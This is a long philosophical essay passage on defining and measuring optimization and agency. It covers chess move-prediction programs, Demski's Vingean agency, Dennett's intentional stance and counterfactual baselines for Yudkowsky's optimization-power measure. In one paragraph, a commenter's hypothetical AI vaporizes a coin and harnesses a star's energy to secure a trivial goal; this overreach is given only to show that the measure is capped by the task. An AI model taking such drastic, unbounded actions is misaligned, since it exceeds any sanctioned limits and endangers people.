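*Matilda* (2026) describes Maia-3 as the most accurate such program, and *Amadeus* (2026), which appeared in September, still builds on it and cites the 57.1 percent figure. *Otter* (2026) uses the history of the game and the time on the clock to predict 55.23 percent of moves in somewhat slower games, compared with a reported 53.25 percent for Maia-2. Those two numbers don't belong in the table because the test games differ.

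All these percentages count how often the human played the move that a program rated most likely. *UniMaia* (2026) distinguishes this from the probability the program assigned to the human's move. That probability is the relevant measure for an opponent like RandomBlue, because it is the chance that a move drawn from the forecast will match the human's.

Kasparov is harder to predict than the average online player. Eighteen years after Yudkowsky's essay, *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette, 2026) tested Maia-2, a program built to predict human moves, on the games of 16 leading players of the twentieth century. Maia-2 predicted 45.2 percent of Kasparov's moves, and 45.3 percent after being tuned on other games of his. Maia-3 might do better, and Maia-2's top category covers everyone rated above 2000, most of whom are much weaker than Kasparov.

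The best evidence on playing strength comes from Allie. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) tested several versions of it, along with Maia, in 7,483 online blitz games against 2,412 people. One version forecast what a player with the opponent's rating would do and drew its move at random from that forecast, much as RandomBlue does. Another always played the most likely move for someone rated 2500, roughly grandmaster level. A third searched through possible continuations before moving, and searched longer where a human would think longer. The table gives the rating at which each performed.

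| Program | Against players rated 1100 | Against players rated 2500 |
|---|---|---|
| Maia | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, move drawn from the forecast | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, likeliest move | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie with search | 1196 | 2528 |

Against weak players, the version that drew its moves from the forecast was about as strong as the people it imitated. Against the strongest, it was more than 350 rating points weaker than the people it imitated, and it scored only 11.1 percent against players rated above 2400, where an equal opponent would score 50 percent. If we treat those scores as chances of winning, the gap is about 2.2 bits per game. So a forecast of individual moves seems to capture nearly all of a weak player's skill but miss much of a strong player's.

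Unlucky draws explain only part of the shortfall. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves for a simplified setting that drawing moves from a perfect forecast of a group of players can't do better than the best player in the group, because it only mixes their choices. Always playing the likeliest move can do better, because players make different mistakes and outvote one another's. One of the paper's programs learned only from players rated up to 1000 and reached about 1500 this way, though a program that learned from players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them. A forecast may therefore contain more chess knowledge than random draws from it show. But even when Allie played its likeliest move, it was 240 points short against players rated 2500.

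Search closed the rest of the gap, raising Allie's performance against those players by nearly 400 points, but its accuracy at predicting moves rose only from 55.7 to 55.9 percent. Those accuracy figures average over players of all levels, and search improved predictions most for the strongest players. Two programs can thus predict moves about equally well even though one wins far more often.

Knowing a player's goal helps to predict the player's moves as well as the result. *Maia-2* (2024) reports that models that predict human moves generally do worse on bad moves than on good ones, because people try to avoid mistakes and the mistakes they do make are more random.

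### Pinballs and gases

Some things that hardly anyone would call optimizers also reach a predictable end by a path that is hard to predict. A commenter under *Belief in Intelligence* gave the example of a pinball, which always ends up in the hole at the bottom even though its path is very hard to calculate, and asked whether gravity is really such a genius. According to the research group AI Impacts, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce, so after 12 bounces an error the size of an atom grows as large as the disks the ball bounces off.

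The pinball seems to meet Yudkowsky's criterion. It stops within a small area, its steps are unpredictable, and nudging the machine changes its path but not its destination. Some people who replied asked who the optimizer was, and one suggested the machine's designer. That may be so, but the criterion concerns only what an observer can predict. Another replied that we do follow the ball's path, but too quickly to notice. From almost anywhere on the table the ball can roll further down, so it does, and if someone blocked the hole we would expect it to end up elsewhere.

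A more useful reply described a simplified pinball machine made of tubes, with junctions where the ball may go left or right. Anyone who knows the probabilities at each junction can prove that the ball will reach the bottom. But knowing the probabilities of each of Kasparov's moves isn't enough to predict that he will win, because one also has to know that he is trying to. The same test applies as with RandomBlue. If the ball passes ten junctions on the way down, it can take 1,024 paths, which leaves up to 10 bits of doubt about the path. All of them lead to the hole, so a ball that followed random draws from the forecast would get there too, and the gap is 0. Yudkowsky also requires that no better description lets us avoid talking about optimization. This excludes the pinball too, because we can just say that the table slopes toward the hole.

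A river is a harder case, because someone who doesn't know the terrain can be fairly sure that the river will reach the sea without knowing any of its bends. Bends drawn without regard to the terrain would take the river over hills, so there is a gap here. One commenter observed that water, unlike a driver, won't go uphill a little to go downhill a lot later. This limits what a river can achieve, but it doesn't remove the gap. If an optimizer needs no mind, it seems reasonable to accept the river as a weak one, at least relative to an ordering that ranks lower ground above higher ground. Accepting it doesn't make everything an optimizer, as another commenter feared it would, because the ball in the tubes still has no gap.

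We can predict that a gas released in one corner of a box will spread evenly through it, although nobody can follow the molecules. One commenter took this as evidence that nature is optimizing for entropy. Yampolskiy similarly compares predicting the outcome of a physical process without tracking its atoms to predicting what an intelligent system will achieve without knowing its steps. But a gas reaches its end state because the movements of very many molecules average out, whereas somebody has to correct a driver's wrong turn.

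Another commenter replied that the gas ends up in a wide target. Being 99.9999 percent sure of an outcome that covers 99.9999 percent of all states means knowing nothing. If a box holds 100 molecules, each equally likely to be in either half, then 96.5 percent of all arrangements have between 40 and 60 molecules in the left half, so reaching that range scores only 0.05 bits. Having all 100 in the left half would score 100 bits.

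This reply depends on counting arrangements of molecules. If someone instead gave equal weight to each possible number of molecules on the left, from 0 to 100, the range from 40 to 60 would cover only 21 of 101 possibilities, which gives 2.3 bits. The independence baseline doesn't depend on that choice. If we use the observer's forecast for each molecule to draw its position independently of the others, the chance of finding between 40 and 60 on the left is still 96.5 percent, so there is no gap.

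## Does an agent stop being one when an observer fully understands it?

A passenger who trusts a local friend to drive to the airport understands the friend mainly by knowing what the friend wants. Abram Demski calls agency understood this way Vingean agency, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who discussed how hard it is to predict anyone smarter than oneself. Demski considers it one important notion of agency among several, with the odd property that it disappears when an observer examines the agent too closely.

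### Alice and Bob

In Demski's example, Bob believes that Alice knows everything he knows, and perhaps more. He needn't share her goals, but he expects her to pursue them at least as effectively as the best plan he can think of would. He can't tell what she will do, so he can only narrow down his expectations by working out what would be good or bad for her goals.

Bob has little need to track Alice's beliefs separately from his own. Suppose Alice wants cheese, and Bob thinks the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. If Alice knows where it is, her probability for "left" is either 0 or 1. Bob considers these equally likely, so his best estimate of her probability is 1/2, the same as his own. When she turns left, he can conclude that the cheese is on the left.

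One commenter doubted that Bob could always manage with a single set of beliefs. If Bob is a mediocre physicist and Alice has just invented general relativity, he may know that she believes space and time are relative without knowing what that means. He should then keep using Newton's physics, even where it contradicts her. Demski replied that Bob can accept her statement as true without understanding it, so he still doesn't need a separate model of her. But Demski was less sure about a case where Alice fills a whiteboard with symbols that Bob can't divide into equations. To predict what she will write next, Bob must remember her habits, such as how often she writes the letter beta, and those are beliefs about Alice rather than about physics.

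At the other end of Demski's spectrum, Alice's behavior is so simple that Bob can predict it completely. Between the two ends, each knows things the other doesn't, and her beliefs do matter to Bob. If he saw someone move the cheese and she didn't, he should expect her to look in the wrong place.

Bob can move along the spectrum by learning more or calculating better, while Alice stays the same. Seeing all her inner workings might not be enough to predict her, because, as another commenter noted, the only way to find out what a complicated system will do may be to run it. Once Bob can predict her every step, knowing what she wants adds nothing to his forecasts, and she no longer has Vingean agency relative to him.

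Demski gives ants as an everyday example. Someone who understands how ants find the food in a house sees almost no Vingean agency in them, but it is usually easier to ignore that knowledge and just think that ants find food. Demski tentatively suggests that being an agent might mean having Vingean agency from *some* perspective. Alice would then remain an agent however well Bob understood her. But this criterion may count too many things as agents. Someone who hears from a reliable astronomer that an asteroid will hit the Earth, but nothing about its path, is also sure of the result and ignorant of the steps, so the asteroid might qualify too.

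Demski worries that the best-known theories of rational choice may leave out the part of agency that appears only when an observer can't foresee everything. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences among gambles obey a few rules of consistency, we can assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. Leonard Savage's version also derives the person's probabilities. Both theorems start from a complete record of what the person would choose, including in situations that will never arise. Anyone with that record could look up the person's next choice, and the utilities would only summarize the record. In practice, though, economists often estimate utilities from a few choices and use them to predict others.

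Some definitions of optimization still apply when the observer has complete knowledge of the system. Demski places Yudkowsky's optimization power near the end of the spectrum where Alice is unpredictable, and Alex Flint's definition of optimization at the opposite end. Under Flint's definition, a system optimizes if it moves toward a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points, even when something disturbs it. An observer who can predict every path the system might take can still check whether the paths converge.

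### The balloon objection

One reader was puzzled about why this would be a problem. Someone who has never seen a helium balloon could use the densities of the gases and Archimedes' principle to predict that it will rise. With enough computing power, the same person could instead follow every molecule and find that the molecules push harder on the bottom of the balloon than on the top. Nobody thinks this casts doubt on the concept of density. Agency, like every other abstraction, becomes dispensable once we can easily compute what lies beneath it.

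The reader is right that a concept can be dispensable without being defective, but Vingean agency depends on what the observer knows, and density doesn't. Someone who follows every molecule of a gas can still divide its mass by its volume and get the same density as everyone else. Bob can't recover Alice's Vingean agency by a similar calculation, because his not knowing what she would do was part of it. At most, he could work out how unpredictable she would be to a less capable observer.

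Demski replied that the problem is how poorly our theories connect. Expected utility theory, which describes agents as choosing whatever has the highest average utility, is in many ways the best-developed account of agency. But it makes no empirical predictions, and it doesn't link agency to other notions of optimization, although they seem closely related. Demski compared this to understanding a balloon atom by atom and noticing that it expands in warm air, but being unable to relate the expansion to temperature because one has no notion of uncertainty. If so, Demski and the reader may not disagree much. Both accept that full knowledge makes talk of agency unnecessary, and Demski takes this as a clue to what the theory is missing.

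### Dennett's Martians

Philosophers had already argued about a similar problem with belief. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. We can work from its physical makeup and the laws of physics, which Dennett calls the physical stance. We can assume that it will work as designed, as when we check an alarm clock's setting to see when it will ring. Or we can take the intentional stance, treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly.

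Dennett holds that anything whose behavior we can reliably and extensively predict from the intentional stance really does have beliefs. He excludes a lectern because the stance gives us no new power to predict what it does. We could say that the lectern wants to stay at the center of the civilized world and therefore stays put, but we already knew that it would stay put.

But if this excludes the lectern, a cleverer observer could apparently exclude us too. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this objection by imagining Martians who find people as simple as engineers find thermostats. They see Wall Street as a mass of particles and can predict, days ahead, the ink marks that will record the closing Dow Jones average. If people aren't believers from the Martians' point of view, whether someone has beliefs would seem to depend on who is observing them.

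Dennett answers that the Martians could predict all this and still miss something objective. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors by telephone, and predict every movement of the broker's fingers and vocal cords. Countless other movements, even by a different person, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Martians who don't see this have missed a real pattern. Similarly, someone who doesn't realize that different kinds of spark plug would work in an engine doesn't understand the engine.

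Dennett then has a Martian and an Earthling compete to make a prediction. They watch Mrs. Gardner answer the telephone in her kitchen. From her side of the conversation, the Earthling gathers that the caller will be home within the hour, is bringing the boss to dinner, and will pick up a bottle of wine on the way. The Earthling predicts that a car will stop in the drive within an hour and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same thing, but only after a huge calculation that includes the car slowing down at an intersection five miles away, where it would otherwise have hit another vehicle. As far as the Martian can tell, the Earthling knows nothing about any of this, so the Martian can't see how the Earthling knew even that the person who went into the shop for the wine would get back into the car, and the Earthling's success looks like magic.

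Dennett points out a flaw in the story. A Martian who enters a contest with an Earthling already treats that Earthling as having beliefs and wanting to win. Even if the Earthling posed as a fellow Martian, the Martian would still be taking the intentional stance toward somebody. Dennett concludes that intelligent beings who communicate and make predictions can't avoid taking this stance toward themselves and one another. The Martians must therefore have the concept of belief, though they might fail to apply it to us. This argument is less helpful for Laplace's demon, because the demon has nobody to talk to and nothing to learn from anyone.

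A listener in Oxford raised another objection, that if the Martian's calculation had included the Earthling, the Martian would have foreseen the Earthling's prediction too and so wouldn't have been surprised by it. Dennett granted this, but said the Martian would still be baffled that machinery so cut off from the relevant events could produce a true sentence about them.

It is debatable whether Dennett's Martian has any reason to be baffled. The Martian can trace how the caller's plans led both to the words on the telephone and to the car's arrival. This doesn't show that the car would also have arrived if a traffic light had been red or the nearest shop had been closed, but the Martian could find that out by calculating what would have happened in those cases. So the Martian has enough information and computing power to see the pattern, and misses it only by never asking about other cases.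 A perfect predictor could see the pattern too, but would never need it to make a forecast.

### Patterns in a fully predictable world

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, counts a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is shorter than a bit-by-bit list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". One example is a picture made of 900 black or white dots, arranged to form five black bars. Listing the dots one by one takes 900 bits. It is usually shorter to give the rule for drawing the bars and then list the dots that break it. If one dot in a hundred breaks the rule, an efficient code can list the exceptions in about 73 bits. If one in four does, the list takes about 730 bits, and if half of them do, it takes all 900 and the pattern is gone.

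Dennett applies this idea to the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It uses a grid of square cells, each either on or off. At each tick, a cell turns on or stays on if exactly three of its eight neighbors are on, keeps its current state if exactly two are, and otherwise turns off or stays off. The game is deterministic, so anyone who knows the starting grid can calculate its whole future without error, as Laplace imagined a demon doing for our universe.

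Even here, people find it useful to talk about things larger than cells, such as gliders, which are five-cell shapes that crawl diagonally across the grid, and eaters, which can destroy a glider in four ticks. One could in principle build a general-purpose computer out of such parts. The writer William Poundstone calculated that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need about 10 trillion cells. With cells a millimeter wide, the screen would be about 3 kilometers across.

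Dennett imagines such a computer playing chess against itself. An observer who knows only the rule for cells can predict the next move by updating a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand ticks, which takes roughly a billion billion updates. An observer who recognizes the game can look for White's best move and predict the gliders that will represent it. This is much quicker but riskier, because the program may play badly or stray debris may break the machine. Both observers can see the entire grid, and nothing in it happens by chance, but only the second has noticed that the cells form a computer playing chess.

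### Is a pattern that nobody needs still real?

A critic may reply that if a perfect predictor doesn't need a pattern, the pattern is real only for weaker minds. The chess description is shorter and requires less calculation, and the reply affects these two advantages differently.

Whether a description is shorter than a cell-by-cell record doesn't depend on who is looking. But an observer who has the starting grid and the rule gains no further information from a description of the chess, because the grid and rule already determine every later grid exactly. By Dennett's lenient test, the chess is still real because its description only has to be shorter than the full record, even if a better description is available. Dennett accepts that two people could interpret someone's beliefs and desires differently, disagree about some of what the person will do, and predict equally well over the long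 run. He thinks there may then be no further fact about which interpretation is right.

The saving in calculation is far more impressive, but it doesn't help an observer with unlimited computing power. Dennett says that predictions from the physical stance trump those from the intentional stance, but usually take an impractical amount of computation. So the critic is right that goals are *useful* only to observers with limited resources, but this doesn't mean that the regularity those goals describe is absent for other observers.

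Yudkowsky's remark that a powerful enough mind could model a human brain like the moving parts of a machine is also about usefulness. *Measuring Optimization Power* explains that assuming a mind is present makes a hypothesis more complicated, and that the observer has to use some evidence to learn what the mind wants and how capable it is. The assumption is useful only if it improves later predictions enough to outweigh the added complexity and the evidence used. It can never help the Martians, whose predictions are already perfect. Dennett could agree with all of this and still say that people have goals, because he asks only whether the intentional stance works for those who try it.

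In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), written before Dennett's essay was published, the computer scientist John McCarthy argued that concepts such as belief are meaningful only within approximate theories. A critic can always undermine these concepts by demanding a definition that settles every case in every possible state of the world, but McCarthy thought this demand was unjustified. If he is right, the fact that the demon doesn't need the concept of belief is little evidence about whether people have beliefs, since the demon doesn't use approximate theories.

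### Do people see more mind in what they can't predict?

Psychologists have tested whether people treat unpredictable things more like agents. In an early study from 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 30 people an animation of moving shapes, and all but one described it as a human drama. Heider later explained that the movements look chaotic until the viewer gives the shapes motives.

Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), in *Making sense by making sentient*, tested this idea on machines. Waytz (2013), in *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, describes five of their studies. In one, people who reported more computer malfunctions also attributed more mind to their computers. Since this was only a correlation, three other studies compared people's judgments of predictable and unpredictable gadgets or robots. In one of these, people read descriptions of gadgets and attributed more humanlike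 qualities to the unpredictable ones. *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* reports that this difference was significant. The other two studies found differences in the same direction.

In the fifth study, people watched videos of a robot, and the experimenters offered a randomly chosen group money for predicting its behavior. That group saw the robot as more humanlike than the others did. The robot was the same for everyone, so the difference came from how much people wanted to predict it.

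Other experiments found similar effects:

| Study | What people encountered | Who or what received more humanlike descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Barrett and Johnson, 2003 | Marbles moved by an electromagnet | Marbles described by people who didn't control the magnet |
| Epley and colleagues, 2008 | A video of two dogs | The less predictable dog |
| Eyssel and colleagues, 2011 | A robot they expected to interact with | The robot presented as unpredictable |

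According to *Seeing Minds in Others*, people tend to explain a machine's behavior by its intentions when they are very uncertain and have no better explanation, for example because they know little about computers. This resembles Demski's spectrum, since people who understand the machine have less need to explain its behavior by what it wants.

But these experiments test when people attribute minds, not what a mind or an agent is. An owner may think a car has a mind of its own when it lurches forward during braking, though it has no more goals than before. These cases also don't quite fit Vingean agency, because Bob expects Alice to succeed, while a computer that keeps malfunctioning keeps failing. In that respect the computer is more like RandomBlue than Deep Blue, so a definition of agency based on these reactions would count malfunctions as evidence of agency.

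Brain scans from the 2010 research showed more activity in regions associated with thinking about other minds when people judged the unpredictable machines. Nicholas Epley, one of the researchers, told Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me* that seeing something as having a mind of its own "may not be mere metaphor". The scans are evidence that people mean it literally when they say a machine has a mind of its own, but they aren't evidence about whether it does.

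In another study, people watched short films of moving shapes, a puppy, a mobile alarm clock and a humanoid robot. They wrote about two of these as if they were human and about the other two objectively. Afterward, they felt better able to understand and predict the ones they had humanized. Waytz says it is still unclear whether they could actually predict them better. Dennett's argument depends on a real improvement, because it relies on the intentional stance making successful predictions. In *Real Patterns*, he contrasts the stance with astrology, whose followers also think they see patterns. People have become rich by selling those patterns, but nobody has done so by betting on them.

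### Agency relative to a frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can measure a system's agency without first making a set of choices, called a reference frame. On the account of agency it adopts, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to what it senses. The paper argues that each of these conditions requires a choice.

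We have to decide where a system's boundary lies, such as whether a thermostat includes the heater. To judge whether the system is the source of its actions, we have to choose which variables to include in a causal model, and two plausible choices can give opposite answers. Whether it adapts depends on what we count as a change. A thermostat with a fixed rule acts differently on cold and warm days, so it adapts if we count changes in behavior but not if we count only changes in the rule.

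Goals are the hardest of the four, because we can describe anything as pursuing one. We could say that a broken thermostat that always produces the same setting has the goal of producing that setting, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Researchers who try to infer a system's goals from its behavior face the same problem. A reward function that gives zero to every outcome is consistent with any behavior, so they need a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, to rule out trivial answers.

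None of this implies that agency vanishes as an observer learns more. Someone sitting on a moving train is at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the ground, and Laplace's demon would agree with both. Likewise, the demon could adopt any frame we specified and check whether the thermostat has agency in it. The observer's knowledge matters only if we choose frames by how useful they are for prediction, a possibility that Abel and colleagues draw from Dennett. By that standard, the demon would have no reason to choose a frame with goals in it.

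The paper also calls the choice of frame arbitrary, which may be too strong. It leaves open which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, and if some principles are better than others, so are some frames. Its argument is philosophical, and it leaves a formal definition and proof to later work.

*A Matter of Time* (Amahury J., 2026) bases agency on how a system maintains itself. In this theory, a system is autonomous if it regenerates the internal structures it depends on as they decay, and it has agency if it anticipates events and adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings accordingly. The theory aims to replace all-or-none judgments with claims that researchers can test at stated timescales. A perfect predictor could test these claims too, so a system wouldn't lose this kind of agency by being fully understood. This kind of agency isn't the same as optimization, though, since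 a thermostat can keep a room near 20 degrees for years without repairing itself.

### An apparent paradox about ideal optimizers

If full understanding removes agency, a perfect optimizer might seem especially likely to lose it. In *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, Kapelko (2026) derives this from two ideas, first that no short formula can describe an agent's behavior, and second that an agent is an optimizer able to tolerate short-term difficulties for the sake of long-term goals. An ideal optimizer always acts rationally, which makes it predictable, so by the first idea it is not an agent.

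Rationality alone doesn't make an agent predictable. Even if the friend in the airport example always took the best route, a passenger without a map still couldn't predict the turns.

Kapelko's own solution is that an agent includes its accumulated experience as well as its source code, so predicting it requires knowing its entire past as well as its code. This explains why ordinary observers can't predict agents, but it doesn't answer the objection from a perfect predictor, who can know that entire past.

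The idea that agents are unpredictable, which Kapelko makes precise with Kolmogorov complexity, has its own problem. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that can produce a given record, and the complexity of an agent's life history is supposed to grow in proportion to time. But in a deterministic world whose starting state takes a finite number of bits to write down, a program can reproduce everything that happens up to a given tick from that state, the laws and the number of the tick. Writing down the number of the millionth tick takes only about 20 bits, and doubling the time adds one more. No life history in such a world could keep growing in complexity at the required rate, so none of its inhabitants would be agents, even those that optimized badly.

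## Can the observer set aside only the knowledge that an optimizer is present?

The most common reply to the objection is that the observer should use the no-optimizer baseline. Alex Altair, who has drafted a series of posts on the theory of optimization, gave this reply to Baker under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. Altair added that nobody has to actually believe that no optimizer is present. An observer who knows about the optimizer will find its success less surprising, but this doesn't make the optimizer weaker.

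*Optimization*, a LessWrong reference page that Yudkowsky last edited in May 2026, still defines the measure this way.

### A robot that tidies a room

Another commenter in the thread gave a numerical example. Suppose you have built a robot that tidies rooms, and a room can be either tidy or untidy. You are almost sure the room will be untidy if you leave the robot out, so you give "tidy" a probability of 1/2048. You put the robot in, the room ends up tidy, and the robot scores −log₂(1/2048) = 11 bits.

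Even complete certainty that the robot will work doesn't affect the score, which depends on how likely you think the room would be to end up tidy without the robot. If you lower that probability to 1/4096, the score rises to 12 bits. The commenter concluded that these bits measure a difference between the world and a counterfactual, unlike the bits in information theory, which measure how much uncertainty an observer has resolved.

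This baseline also reverses the trend that troubled Baker's defenders. When the baseline is the observer's current belief, learning more tends to lower the average score. Here, learning more about the world without the robot can never lower the average as long as the robot's own result stays the same, because minus the logarithm is a convex function. Suppose the 1/2048 averages over two equally common kinds of day. The chance that the room gets tidied without the robot is 3 in 4,096 when a flatmate is at home and 1 in 4,096 when the flatmate is away. If you check each day, the robot scores 10.4 bits or 12 bits, which averages 11.2, compared with 11 bits if you don't check.

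With the no-optimizer baseline, nobody can raise a score by adding bad outcomes to the list, either. Another commenter imagined adding a huge number of ways for the laws of physics to break. Avoiding them doesn't raise the score, because the laws would have held without an optimizer.

A drawback of this approach is that the task limits the score. No robot can score more than 11 bits for tidying this room, however capable it is. A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* described an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads on its next toss. The AI might vaporize the coin and harness the energy of a star to keep checking that the coin was gone. It would still score only about 1 bit, because the coin had an even chance of not landing heads.

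### Two ways to suppose the optimizer absent

*Optimisation Measures* describes the default distribution as the state of affairs either before anyone optimizes or in a counterfactual world where nobody does. For the robot, the two are nearly the same, since a messy room stays messy. They differ for a thermostat that finds the room at 20 degrees at midnight and keeps it there until morning. Nothing has improved since midnight, but without the thermostat the room would have cooled to 11 degrees. So the baseline has to be the world without the optimizer, rather than the world before it acted.

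An observer can suppose that an optimizer is absent in two ways. Conditioning means treating the absence as evidence and revising every other belief in light of it. Intervention means imagining that the optimizer is removed and changing only what its removal would cause. Yudkowsky uses the language of conditioning in his post when he mentions surprise "conditional on the hypothesis that there were no optimization processes around". But the robot example is about what happens if you don't put the robot in, which is closer to intervention.

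Suppose the owner runs the robot only on mornings when the room is messy. Today the robot ran, and by noon the room was tidy.

- **Conditioning.** Set aside the knowledge that the robot ran, and suppose that it didn't. Then the room must have been tidy already, so it would almost certainly have been tidy at noon. The robot scores about 0 bits.
- **Intervention.** The robot did run, so the room was messy at breakfast. Keep the mess and take away the robot. The chance of a tidy room at noon is 1/2048, and the robot scores 11 bits.

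Intervention gives the sensible answer here, since the robot did the tidying. Conditioning fails because the robot's absence would be evidence about the room. This problem is common because people tend to put optimizers where they need them. For example, houses without heating are more common in warm places, so a house's lack of heating is evidence that its rooms are warm.

For a perfect predictor, conditioning on the robot's absence gives an undefined result. A conditional probability is normally the probability that two things are both true, divided by the probability of the condition. The demon knows that the robot is there and gives its absence a probability of 0, so the calculation is 0 divided by 0. The storm parable in *[ASoT] Probability Infects Concepts it Touches* illustrates the same difficulty, since the weather expert couldn't imagine a calm day without also changing the weather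 of the days before.

The demon can get around this by intervening. It deletes the robot at nine o'clock and calculates forward from there, even though the actual past could not have led to a room without a robot. One commenter under the storm parable thought that people already understand "what if" questions in roughly this way, keeping fixed whatever they would normally consider in that context without tracing every cause back to the underlying physics.

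Deleting only one thing from a world can be hard to define, though. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who lives in the world she is trying to improve. Alexei can treat the game as a function and choose among its inputs. Emmy's environment contains Emmy, so her choice is another fact about it, and she only ever makes one choice. You are in Alexei's position with respect to the room, because you can put the robot in or leave it out. For the demon, the robot's presence is one more fact about the universe, and somebody has to specify what changing that fact alone would involve, including whether air fills the space where the robot was. Such details hardly affect what a room is like by noon, but in a chaotic system they could change the outcome later.

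### Zero or infinity

Suppose the demon has settled on an exact way to remove the optimizer. Since the world is deterministic, only one outcome can follow, and the baseline gives it a probability of 1. Call it *y*, and call the actual outcome *x*. Then:

- OP(x) = 0 if *y* is at least as good as *x*
- OP(x) = ∞ if *y* is worse than *x*

In the first case, the set of outcomes at least as good as *x* contains *y*, so its probability is 1 and the score is 0. In the second case, the set does not contain *y*, so its probability is 0 and the score is infinite, because it is minus the logarithm of 0.

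So Baker was wrong to think that nothing would be an optimizer for someone who knew everything, at least on this baseline. The demon can still tell that the thermostat made the room better than it would have been. But the demon can no longer tell *how much* optimization took place. Take a morning when the bedroom would be at 11 degrees without any device, with temperatures nearer to 20 ranking higher:

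| Device | Temperature reached | Demon's score in bits | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working thermostat | 20 | ∞ | 1 |
| Feeble heater | 14 | ∞ | 1/3 |
| Heater that never switches on | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Fan that draws in cold air | 8 | 0 | −1/3 |

The score in bits doesn't distinguish the thermostat from the feeble heater, or the useless heater from the harmful fan. Averaging over many mornings doesn't help, because a device that improves on the baseline once in a thousand mornings has the same infinite average as one that improves on it every morning.

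The commenter who brought up the robot remarked that we have to avoid probabilities of 0, as Bayesians usually do. This is good advice for people, who should never be completely sure that a room won't get tidied, but it doesn't help the demon, because the demon really is certain about what will happen.

The last column of the table is based on a suggestion by another commenter in the same thread, who proposed giving up bits if the measure is to take account of utilities. It divides the improvement in utility over the baseline by the largest possible improvement, where utility is minus the distance from 20 degrees. This works even when the baseline is a single outcome, so the loss of degrees of optimization comes from measuring in bits, not from the counterfactual itself. But it needs utilities with an upper limit, while the original measure needed only a ranking. The commenter also suggested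 dividing the improvement by the baseline's standard deviation, which fails for the demon because its baseline has a standard deviation of 0.

### Can an experiment replace the imagined world?

One commenter who sympathized with Baker had a more basic worry, that optimization power would be a fact about our beliefs as much as about the robot. The commenter's reason was that the baseline is made of counterfactuals, which exist in the mind. The world goes only one way, on this view, so if we know that the robot cleans the room, no relevant alternative is left.

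The reply was that this objection would count against using counterfactuals to define anything, and that anyone who dislikes counterfactuals can run the controlled experiment with two messy rooms instead.

The experiment replaces imagination with evidence, but one run with the robot and one without show only whether the robot's room ended up better, which is all the demon learned too. Establishing a figure of 11 bits takes many more runs. Even if the room stayed untidy in every run without the robot, the observer would need about 6,100 such runs to be 95 percent confident that the chance of a tidy room was below 1 in 2,048.

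Those runs also have to differ, because in a deterministic world identical rooms have identical futures. Whoever designs the experiment decides what may vary, such as where the clothes lie or when the flatmate comes home, and the score depends on that decision. After that, the demon can calculate the exact frequency of tidy rooms and get a finite number of bits. So optimization can still come in degrees for an observer who knows everything, provided that someone specifies which differences to average over.

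The worry about counterfactuals partly remains, because the second room shows only its own outcome and we have to assume that the first would have gone the same way. But a drug trial depends on the same assumption about its control group, and hardly anyone concludes from this that the drug's effect exists only in the researcher's mind.

### Finding the optimizer to remove

Demski has a different objection, which applies to ordinary observers as well as to the demon. In the airport example, drawing routes from the passenger's actual beliefs won't give a baseline, because the passenger expects the car to arrive on time whichever way it turns. To build the baseline, the passenger has to forget the friend's competence and remember everything else. Demski grants that it's often clear how to do this, but he suspects that a general procedure would need a way to detect agents, since one has to identify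 an agent before one can selectively forget it. If he's right, the measure can only be used to check things already suspected of being agents.

Altair answered with two everyday cases. In the first, someone climbs a hill expecting a natural forest, sees a grid of suburban houses, and realizes at once that some optimizer has been at work. In the second, someone who admires a competent friend gauges that competence by imagining what a typical person would have done. Altair found nothing strange about this operation and thought that people's models of the world allow it. Demski agreed that people can do it, but doubted that there was a satisfying mathematical version that didn't already rely on a detector.

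The two cases help less than they seem to. The walker on the hill had no knowledge of an optimizer to set aside, so the walker's actual forecast could serve as the baseline. A demon would have expected the houses, so its forecast could not. The case of the competent friend replaces the friend with a typical person, which isn't the same as removing them. A typical local driver would also reach the airport, so by this standard the friend who drove there would score almost nothing.

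*Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), by the AI researcher Daniel Filan, had already shown why it matters to identify the optimizer separately. Filan considers definitions on which a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system didn't exist or did something random, and counts Yudkowsky's among them. A bottle cap meets this standard for keeping water in the bottle, because the water would probably escape without it. Yudkowsky can exclude the cap, since it is simpler to describe as a rigid object of a certain shape than as an optimizer. Filan's liver is harder to exclude because it is complicated. Without it Filan would be dead and earning nothing, yet it seems wrong to say that the liver is optimizing Filan's bank balance. As with the asteroid, a large score shows only that the result depends on the thing being scored.

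The measure can also underestimate optimization. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan imagines playing Go well while Shin Jinseo, one of the world's best players, stands unnoticed behind him. If Filan vanished or began to play badly, Shin would take over and do even better. If Shin would win 99 percent of the time, Filan's win scores about 0.01 bits, even though Filan thought hard about every move.

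One reader replied that if Filan only wants his side to win, then failing to hand over to Shin really is a shortcoming, though he may be optimizing strongly for something else, such as winning by himself. This is a fair point about goals, but it doesn't fix the problem with the baseline. A player who isn't there can't win by himself, so any win would score infinitely many bits under that goal.

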